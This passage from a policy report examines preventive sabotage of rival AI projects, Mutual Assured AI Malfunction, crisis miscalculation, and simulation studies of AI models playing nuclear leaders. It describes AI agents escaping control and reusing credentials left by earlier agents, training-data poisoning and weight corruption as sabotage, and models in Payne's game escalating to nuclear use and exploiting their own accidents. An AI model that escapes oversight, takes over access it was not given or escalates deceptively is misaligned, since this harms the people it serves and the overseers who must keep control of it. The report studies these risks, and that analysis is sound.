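These numbers are invented, but C can be read as a risk of nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war would be as bad as the feared loss, so that it also counts as 100. C = 20 could then stand for a one-in-five chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Against a country with nuclear weapons, even a one-in-three chance would make C larger than 30, and no value of p would then justify an attack with q = 0.3.

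The rule leaves out the possibility that an attack creates the danger it was supposed to prevent, as may have happened in Iraq. Let r be the chance that an attack provokes the feared outcome when it would not otherwise have happened. The benefit of attacking falls to

p × q × L − (1 − p) × r × L

If p = 0.3, q = 0.3 and r = 0.1, this is 9 − 7 = 2. An attack that cost 5 would be worthwhile under the simple rule, because 9 is more than 5, but not once the risk of provocation is included, because 2 is less than 5. The evidence that China is not yet racing for superintelligence matters because an attack might persuade it to start.

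An attack must also be better than every alternative, not just doing nothing. If p = 0.2, the cheaper sabotage in the table is worth 6 and costs 5, a net gain of 1. Negotiations with only a 10% chance of preventing the outcome would be worth 2. If they cost 0.5, their net gain would be 1.5, making them the better choice.

The hardest number to estimate is p, and frightened or poorly informed officials may get it badly wrong. The fewer downsides they see in an attack, the smaller the overestimate of p that would lead them to launch one.

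### Why covert sabotage is more tempting

A missile strike is hard to deny, and the victim's government would face strong pressure to respond. With sabotage, the victim may never learn that it was attacked. Suppose a missile strike would bring the attacker a loss of 20, mostly from the risk of war. If the victim has a one-in-four chance of discovering sabotage and responding just as strongly, the expected loss from sabotage is 5. This is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

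Sabotage of an AI project is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong by themselves, and a developer may blame a poor result on bad data or faulty chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could poison training data, corrupt a model's weights or interfere with the software that handles failing chips. They suggest that an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough to spy on most companies' projects.

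Mueller points out that good defences do not reliably deter a state that would lose very little by attacking, even if the attack would probably fail. In the last row of the table, for example, an attack with a 5% chance of working can still look worthwhile because the state would lose almost nothing by trying.

Sabotage that stays hidden usually does less damage, however. Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Sabotage can also lead to open force if the first attempts fail. Saboteurs damaged parts of the Osirak reactor in a warehouse two years before Israel bombed it. A government that authorises a covert operation because it carries little risk may therefore be taking the first step towards an open attack.

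### Stopping a system that might escape

The argument for an attack changes when the fear is that an AI will escape, because an escape would hurt the rival too. A government that hopes to dominate the world has no reason to listen to objections, but no government wants its own AI to run loose. A warning with good evidence might therefore persuade the rival to stop, with much less harm than an attack. However, the evidence may come from spies inside the rival's laboratory, and a government that reveals it will probably lose them.

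An attack would be most useful while the system was still in one data centre, but at that stage its operators could also turn it off. After copies had spread, bombing the original site would achieve little and might kill the engineers who knew most about the system. Force might help for a short period between those two stages, if the operators had lost control of their own computers but the weights had not left the data centre. A foreign government would have to recognise that moment from outside, and even OpenAI needed nine days in July 2026 to be sure it had switched off its own models.

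Sabotage might even cause an escape. A hacker who breaks into a laboratory opens a path that an AI agent could use to escape, and agents at OpenAI have already used credentials and files that earlier agents left behind. Tampering with weights or training data could also damage the training that makes a model follow rules.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race for dominance. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, so it would not start, or would stop before the danger point.

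Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that wants to survive has reason to interfere if a rival tries to build a superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They think that interfering is relatively easy and that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". The table lists the steps of escalation they describe and what a victim would probably notice at each one.

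| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages, breaking into staff devices | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Poor results that may look like bad luck |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant | An attack, but perhaps not who was behind it |
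| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | An attack and probably its source |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Open conflict |

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the first steps would be enough and think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But the later steps matter to the theory, because the attacker has to be able to threaten something worse if a developer repairs its computers and carries on.

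The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if the state knows that its rivals are ready to sabotage a dangerous project. Each state must also know the steps on the escalation ladder, so that it does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Rivals also need to tell a project aimed at dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections for this, some of them by AI systems that would study a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model.

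States would also have to stay vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their largest AI data centres. They think fortification would be impractical, since an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. They also propose placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which the threat of sabotage or attack might not deter.

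They claim that this would produce a standoff without a long treaty negotiation, and that the standoff would delay superintelligence and prevent many losses of control. They do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states would accept inspections to avoid sabotage, and could then develop AI more openly. They also mention shared off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together.

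### Can the threat deter anyone?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because the punishment would be almost certain and vastly worse than any gain. A state that loses an AI project to sabotage may lose only the money it spent. Let V be the value of success, I the cost of the project and s the chance that rivals stop it. If nothing else is at stake, the project is worth starting whenever

(1 − s) × V > I

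With V = 100 and I = 10, sabotage deters the state only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, a rival would need seven independent attempts to get above 90%. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the victim would repair its defences after each one it discovered.

The word "assured" in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs a good deal of support. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of losing control of AI, looked for changes that would let MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence. In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised further objections, some of which *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats. It argues that neither the United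 States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

The lack of a red line may be the most serious problem. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded, but AI improves gradually, and most of the work that leads towards superintelligence also leads to better products. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the danger of "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. Companies are already handing more of that work to AI, and it will be hard to tell when humans have stopped contributing anything important. A state could draw the line earlier, for example at a certain amount of computing power. That would be easier to see, but fewer people would believe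 a threat to sabotage activity that may be harmless. Mueller adds that an exact red line lets a rival safely go right up to it.

An agreed red line is useless if nobody can see who crosses it, and a state might cross it inside an undeclared data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spies can learn a great deal and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to allow inspections. That is possible, but a government might also respond to the threat by hiding its work better, as Iraq did after Osirak. An inspector's report would also help a potential attacker choose targets.

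Dispersed computing makes AI projects harder to detect and sabotage. The critics from RAND count hundreds of targets because they consider everything that supports a country's AI industry. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues requires disabling only the project that threatens to pull far ahead, which today would probably depend on a few very large sites. Their argument is stronger than the critics' as long as frontier training needs such sites. If developers learn to spread training across many smaller ones, the chance of stopping a project will fall. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may become less centralised and suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help if it does.

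The victim might also retaliate. A state could try to deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI, but this threat is weak against a state that is already losing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr compare the exchange to giving up a rook to take a queen. This supports MAIM's claim that a lagging state would carry out its threat, but it also makes the situation less stable. The leading state would have to threaten something worse than an equal response, such as an attack on military bases or power supplies, and each side might then expect the other to back down.

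The proposed move of data centres away from cities would save lives if an attack came, but it would also lower the cost of attacking, C in the rule above, and so make an attack more tempting. Mueller notes that a state might do the reverse and place valuable sites near civilians, so that rivals would expect an attack to escalate. That would use the civilians as hostages, though nuclear deterrence does something similar.

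Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as an account of why states would be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects than as a description of a stable arrangement. States probably will spy on rival projects and may quietly damage some of them. It is much less certain that the threat of sabotage would persuade a government to give up a project it considered vital. A standoff in which both sides keep testing how much sabotage the other will tolerate could also easily turn into a larger conflict.

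### Protection and reassurance

A state that wants to avoid a preventive attack can also make itself harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Resilience lowers q for an attacker. It also lowers L for the defender, which has less reason to strike first if it could survive a rival's advantage. But resilience can create its own security dilemma, because a rival that believes in MAIM may see a hardened data centre as preparation for a bid to dominate.

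Reassurance is meant to lower p, the rival's estimate of the danger. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if it became able to. They present this as good for the United States, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than easier to win.

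A rival has three reasons to doubt that the United States will trample it. A decisive advantage may be impossible, the United States may not be the one to get it, and it may choose not to use it that way. Suppose the rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 70%, and the chance that it would then trample others at 60%. Multiplying these gives p = 0.21, which is above the 0.17 threshold for covert sabotage. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 40%, p falls to 0.14 and covert sabotage is no longer worthwhile, even though the rival still fears being trampled. For the sabotage in the table with a threshold of only 0.10, the last figure would have to fall below about 29%. Reassurance is therefore more likely to prevent missile strikes than minor hacking.

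In their 2025 defense of deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. They accept that reassurance would probably fail with a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it.

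Two problems make promises about future AI hard to believe. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A president who breaks a promise today may lose allies and trade, but a state with overwhelming power might not care about those losses. A promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain, and a decisive advantage would make the gain enormous. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and the same president may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

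Both problems seriously weaken diplomatic promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that had just been overpowered would be unable to punish anyone. But a public promise is easy to make, and one from a government with a record of restraint may slightly reduce a rival's fear.

Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. A rival could read the published document but could not check whether the model followed it. The developer could also train a different version for the armed forces. The promise would be more credible if foreign experts could test the military model, but such testing is hard to imagine at present.

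Rivals are more likely to believe new rules on who may use a powerful system, or take the country to war, if the rules require several institutions to agree. A law requiring Congress to approve certain uses of AI would be public, and repealing it would take time and attract attention, which would give a rival some warning. It would give less protection against a president who ignores the law, or against secret programmes that most of Congress knows nothing about.

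A rival has most reason to trust measures that remove the ability to attack, which Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees". They also consider hardware that would prevent AI systems from gaining certain capabilities. If a rival could inspect the chips, and replacing them would take years, it would not need to trust any American leader's intentions during that time. The guarantee would only need to last until the rival caught up or found another way to protect itself. But the hardware would have to block dangerous uses without blocking ordinary ones, and nobody has shown how to do that for a general-purpose model.

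## How governments could miscalculate

To decide well whether to attack a rival's AI project, a government needs accurate beliefs about the rival. A miscalculation is a decision that leads to conflict because it rests on a wrong belief about the rival's power, intentions or actions. A government that knows the odds, takes the risk and loses has not miscalculated in this sense.

Acts that nobody meant to be dangerous can also make a crisis worse. Accidental escalation is an act that looks hostile but no government ordered. Inadvertent escalation is an act that a government ordered without foreseeing how the other side would take it. Both happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. An American U-2 pilot flying to the North Pole to collect air samples lost his way and flew over eastern Siberia, where Soviet fighters tried to intercept him. Near Cuba, American destroyers dropped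 small practice charges, on the US Navy's orders, to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. The Navy did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo or that its officers might think war had begun.

An AI agent that escapes its test and enters a foreign ministry's computers causes accidental escalation, and the foreign government miscalculates if it mistakes the escape for an attack and retaliates. A government may escalate inadvertently if it sends an agent to map a rival's power grid as a precaution and frightens the rival more than anyone expected. Tighter control over AI agents helps to prevent accidental escalation, but it doesn't prevent the inadvertent kind, because the agent is following orders.

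### Why two states might fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find one.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

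Now suppose that each state has secrets that make it optimistic. A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 40%. A will not accept less than 70, and B will not give more than 50, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, if p₁ is A's estimate of its own chance of winning, p₂ is B's estimate of A's chance, and the costs of war c₁ and c₂ are shares of the prize, the two cannot agree when

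p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. If war cost each side 30 instead of 10, there would again be a range of settlements that both states preferred to war, even if they were just as wrong about their chances of winning. This is one reason nuclear-armed states can be quite overoptimistic without going to war. They have less protection in a conflict that they expect to do little damage, such as an exchange of cyberattacks.

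The two states could in principle compare their secrets and agree on the true odds. But a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival has no reason to believe such claims, even when they are true. Proving an advantage may also destroy it. If a state reveals a secret way into its rival's network, for example, the rival can close it. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy's hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. It would then misjudge its own strength as well as its enemy's.

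Fearon also explained how states can fight even when neither has miscalculated. A state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it is stronger, so a rival may attack preventively. Better information would not solve this problem.

### How officials misread each other

In Fearon's account, states reason well from incomplete information. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis showed that real officials also reason badly in predictable ways. They fit new evidence to what they already believe. They tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. They often credit their own influence when a rival does something helpful, but assume the harm was intended when it does something harmful.

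An official in Beijing who assumed that the American government and American companies act together could easily have misread the events of November 2026. Within four days, Washington tightened its chip controls, OpenAI released its strongest public model and Trump met Xi. These events might have looked like a single campaign to pressure China, although companies choose their own release dates. An American official could make the same mistake by assuming that one office in Beijing had directed all six Chinese companies accused of copying American models.

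### The fear of being attacked first

Thomas Schelling described a third route to war, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other is afraid. Either might then shoot in what he considers self-defence.

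Suppose that striking first in a crisis would cost a state 60, mostly from the enemy's remaining weapons, and that waiting would cost it 100 if the enemy struck and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, the state does better by striking when

100q > 60

so when q is above 0.6. If new technology let the first attacker disable most of the other side's weapons, striking first might cost only 20, and the threshold would fall to 0.2. The enemy's threshold would fall too, and each side would know it. A state that had put q at 0.1 might now raise its estimate simply because it knew that the enemy had more reason to be nervous.

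War could start in this example even though nobody wants one, and even if the technology does not work. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a disarming attack might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Fearon may well be right that AI cannot cancel a nuclear deterrent, but this risk would remain unless officials on both sides believed that too.

States try to protect themselves with warning systems. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss an attack but more likely to raise a false alarm. A rival that knows a state may respond quickly to false alarms has another reason to strike first.

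### Two scares in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a warning centre near Moscow received satellite alerts that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, apparently because commanders took it for a spy plane. The officer on duty at the centre, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radar found nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket flames.

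Petrov's doubt was also statistically sound. If a system gives one false alarm a year and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, an alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than true. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10, an alarm is only ten times more likely to be false. Officials therefore have the most reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

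It is hard to establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though many people credit him with it. Only his superiors could have decided to launch, and they would probably have waited for radar to confirm the missiles. Much of the story comes from the recollections of Petrov and his former commander, and it became public only in the 1990s.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Its spies had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, under a programme called RYaN. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, officers abroad sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, although they did not believe the reports themselves.

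Historians still disagree about how much Able Archer frightened Soviet leaders. An American government review written in 1990 and released in 2015 concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders and their allies knew Able Archer was an exercise and did not expect an attack. American intelligence also concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. If the 1990 review is right, Able Archer was an inadvertent escalation that stopped early. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against putting American forces on alert in response.

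Petrov and Perroots both had a little time and a reason to doubt the obvious interpretation. AI might help such people by comparing more sources of evidence, but there are no records of a real nuclear missile attack on which to train a warning system. An AI system would have to learn from tests and simulations, and it might be most confident in situations its designers had not imagined.

### Why AI is easy to misjudge

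Governments have misjudged even weapons that can be counted, as the American belief in a missile gap showed. AI capability cannot be counted, and it changes faster than most intelligence estimates do. Zero Energy is a British hacking test whose builders predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it. An official who believed them would have been badly out of date by December.

The same result could also lead an official to expect too much. A defence ministry might read "hardest test solved" and conclude that its own systems were already open to attack. Another might learn that nobody defended the simulated network and wrongly dismiss the result altogether.

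Officials who ask experts when advanced AI will arrive may get very different answers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that plans on Kreps's date has time to watch and negotiate, while one that plans on Brundage's has almost none, so each may find the other's behaviour hard to explain.

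A crisis would leave governments less time to correct a misjudgment. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers might have to cope with huge amounts of AI-generated data while making rapid decisions, and that AGI could make large-scale deception easier. A third party might deceive two governments in the hope of profiting from a quarrel between them. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI could reduce misperception, because it might not share the emotions and mental shortcuts that mislead people.

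### Would a faster race be a clearer one?

Kreps builds on this hope by arguing that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If this period causes the danger, moving through it faster should reduce the danger.

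She also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. It could estimate the economic effects of sanctions, the domestic consequences of a blockade or the risk that a fight between two countries' allies would spread. Governments and companies would build their own simulation systems but agree on common ways to test them and present the results. Rivals could then roughly agree on the likely effects of a particular move, even if they disliked each other.

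Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because AI can transform the situation within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers had decades to develop ideas about deterrence and set up contacts between their armed forces. He also thinks competition is already weakening precautions. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy under which it might relax its safeguards if others did so.

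One of Brundage's scenarios is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow. He compares it to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell steeply within minutes. A five-second pause in trading on one futures market helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon. No comparable authority can pause a war, and Brundage warns that even direct communication lines between governments may be too slow unless states prepare them for this kind of event.

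Kreps's argument depends heavily on governments being able to see each other's test results, scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a state that reveals these things may lose out to one that doesn't. Authoritarian governments in particular might prefer secrecy. But a race strengthens the reasons for secrecy, so governments may well see less of each other's progress as the race speeds up. Her proposal makes more sense as a case for openness, however fast the race goes.

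Shortening a dangerous period helps only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. If the risk of war is 1% a year for 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. Halving the period to 10 years reduces it to about 10%. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 3%, the total rises to 26%, and going slowly would have been safer. The break-even point is about 2% a year. Nobody knows the real figures, and AGI might not end the ambiguity, since rivals would still want to know whose AGI was better.

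### AI models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI models behave when they play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries and chose each country's moves from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in all.

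All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and they kept building up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed and benefited from it. In the scenario that began without any conflict, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per two-week simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept.

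*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a game designed for studying bluff and error. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

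| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Twice, just before all-out war, an opponent cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted that it would hold back again. In both cases the opponent had studied GPT-5.2 carefully but failed to account for the change in its situation, a mistake intelligence agencies also make.

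The game also simulated accidents by replacing a model's chosen nuclear-level action with something more extreme 5% to 15% of the time. Only the model that had chosen the action could tell that the result was accidental. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents, after it had chosen something slightly or considerably less extreme. Some models even tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that they would now appear reckless to the rival.

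Payne found that no model ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions of some kind. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. However, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so some of their aggression may have come simply from learning how to win. Payne also had too few games to draw firm statistical conclusions and could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of other features of the scenario.

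### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked AI models for advice instead of staging a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them crises. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by varying which country was asking and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

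The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers, but recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.AI's GLM. Both developers are Chinese, so the results do not support a simple contrast between American and Chinese AI. The rate also varied by country, averaging 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States across all models. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies, and the researchers do not call it bias.

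The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 40% of the time on a certain question, and two officials each ask it once, there is a 48% chance that only one of them will get that recommendation. They may mistake this for a real difference of opinion between advisers.

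The rates in the two recent studies look very different, partly because they measure different things. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns and had two players, so each game contained about 32 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of the games would include it. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's scoring rules, from the way each side's escalation provoked the other, or from differences between the models. Jensen and colleagues gave models no chance to negotiate or ask for more information. When they let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, the models proposed conditional cooperation in all 14 rejections in the arms control scenarios.

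### What the simulations mean for governments that take AI advice

None of these studies tested a government or measured whether a president would make worse decisions with an AI adviser than without one. Officials could ignore a reckless recommendation, or the options an AI system proposes could gradually shape what they consider reasonable. Rivera and colleagues worry that people under pressure may come to approve a system's proposals with little thought, so that the system in effect makes the decisions.

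Comparisons with human players are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from people, but they cite a study by Max Lamparth and others in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A government may choose which language its model uses without realizing that the choice could affect the model's strategic advice.

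The experiments suggest that a government should not rely on a single answer or on tests without time pressure, since GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much when a deadline approached. The government should instead ask the same question several times in different wording. That takes time and a willingness to hear conflicting answers, both of which are scarce in a crisis.

Kreps hopes that shared simulations would bring rivals' expectations closer together. The tests by Jensen and colleagues also cast some doubt on this, because the same model gave different countries different advice about otherwise identical situations. Her idea could still work, since forecasting consequences is a different task from recommending a policy, but two governments using the same software would not necessarily reach the same view of a crisis.

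### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping tried to address one part of this problem on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The point appears in both the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind.

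On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders have to rely on Bessent's description.

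Bessent's wording left unclear which military actions would require a human and what that human would have to do. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the others might not. He did not define "major", and an AI-guided cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity could seem major to the victim but limited to the attacker. "Involved" could mean that a general chose the plan or that an officer had ten seconds to press a button.

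A flash war could begin without breaking the understanding in its narrower form. An automated defence system might jam a drone, the other side's system might respond by disabling a radar, and each later step might be only slightly larger than the one before. None of the early steps would be a major operation, and by the time one was, leaders would be deciding whether to continue a war that had already started.

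Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear rules on which decisions humans must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Working through them could help the two governments decide what "major" should mean.

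Compliance would be hard to check. A foreign inspector could not easily tell whether a person had made a decision or only approved a computer's recommendation, and a state could remove that person overnight by changing the software. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

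Even if governments kept a promise of human control, it would mainly reduce accidental escalation. People ordered the practice depth charges in 1962 and planned Able Archer, and people would still decide how to interpret an ambiguous test score or an intruder in the power grid. Petrov's presence helped because he had other evidence to consider and felt able to disagree with the computer. An officer with only an AI system's summary and a few seconds to approve it would lack both advantages but still satisfy Bessent's wording.

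## What the United Nations can do in an AI crisis

Two governments that distrust each other's account of an incident may still listen to a third party. The United Nations can provide one through its Security Council, General Assembly or Secretary-General. Its work falls into crisis diplomacy, in which officials try to stop a particular quarrel from becoming a war, often within days, and rule-making, in which governments agree in advance on what anyone may build or do. Rule-making usually takes years. A government that rejects UN rules on AI may still want UN help in a crisis.

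### How a dispute reaches the Security Council

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. Of its fifteen members, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member state bring the Security Council a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one. The state need not be the victim or know who is to blame. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General raise any matter that in his opinion may threaten peace. Secretaries-General have seldom invoked it openly, though António Guterres did so in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Under the Council's rules, its president, a post that passes to a different member each month, must call a meeting when either article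 is invoked.

| What the Council can do | Articles | Possible use after an AI escape | Can a permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a debate | 35, 99 | Hear the victim, the suspected state and the developer | No |
| Investigate | 34 | Send experts to examine logs and computers | Usually |
| Recommend a settlement | 36–38 | Propose talks or compensation | Yes, unless it has to abstain |
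| Call for temporary steps | 40 | Ask for a pause in retaliation and the preservation of records | Yes |
| Order measures short of force | 41 | Make states disconnect infected computers, or impose sanctions | Yes |
| Authorise force | 42 | Destroy a data centre that a government refuses to close | Yes |

The Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can order anything under Articles 41 or 42. The threat does not have to be intentional. In September 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, and a runaway AI system could qualify on the same reasoning. But *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the questions the Council has left undeveloped, so Council members would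 have to argue about it during the crisis.

Some of the old wording in the UN Charter suits AI surprisingly well. Article 41 lets the Security Council interrupt postal, telegraphic and radio links and "other means of communication", which would cover internet connections. Temporary steps under Article 40 do not affect anyone's rights or claims, so a government that agreed to a pause would not be admitting fault.

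### The veto and ways around it

Security Council decisions on anything except procedure need nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it may abstain. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on proposals for settling it peacefully, but states have mostly ignored this for decades, and the requirement does not apply to votes on orders or the use of force.

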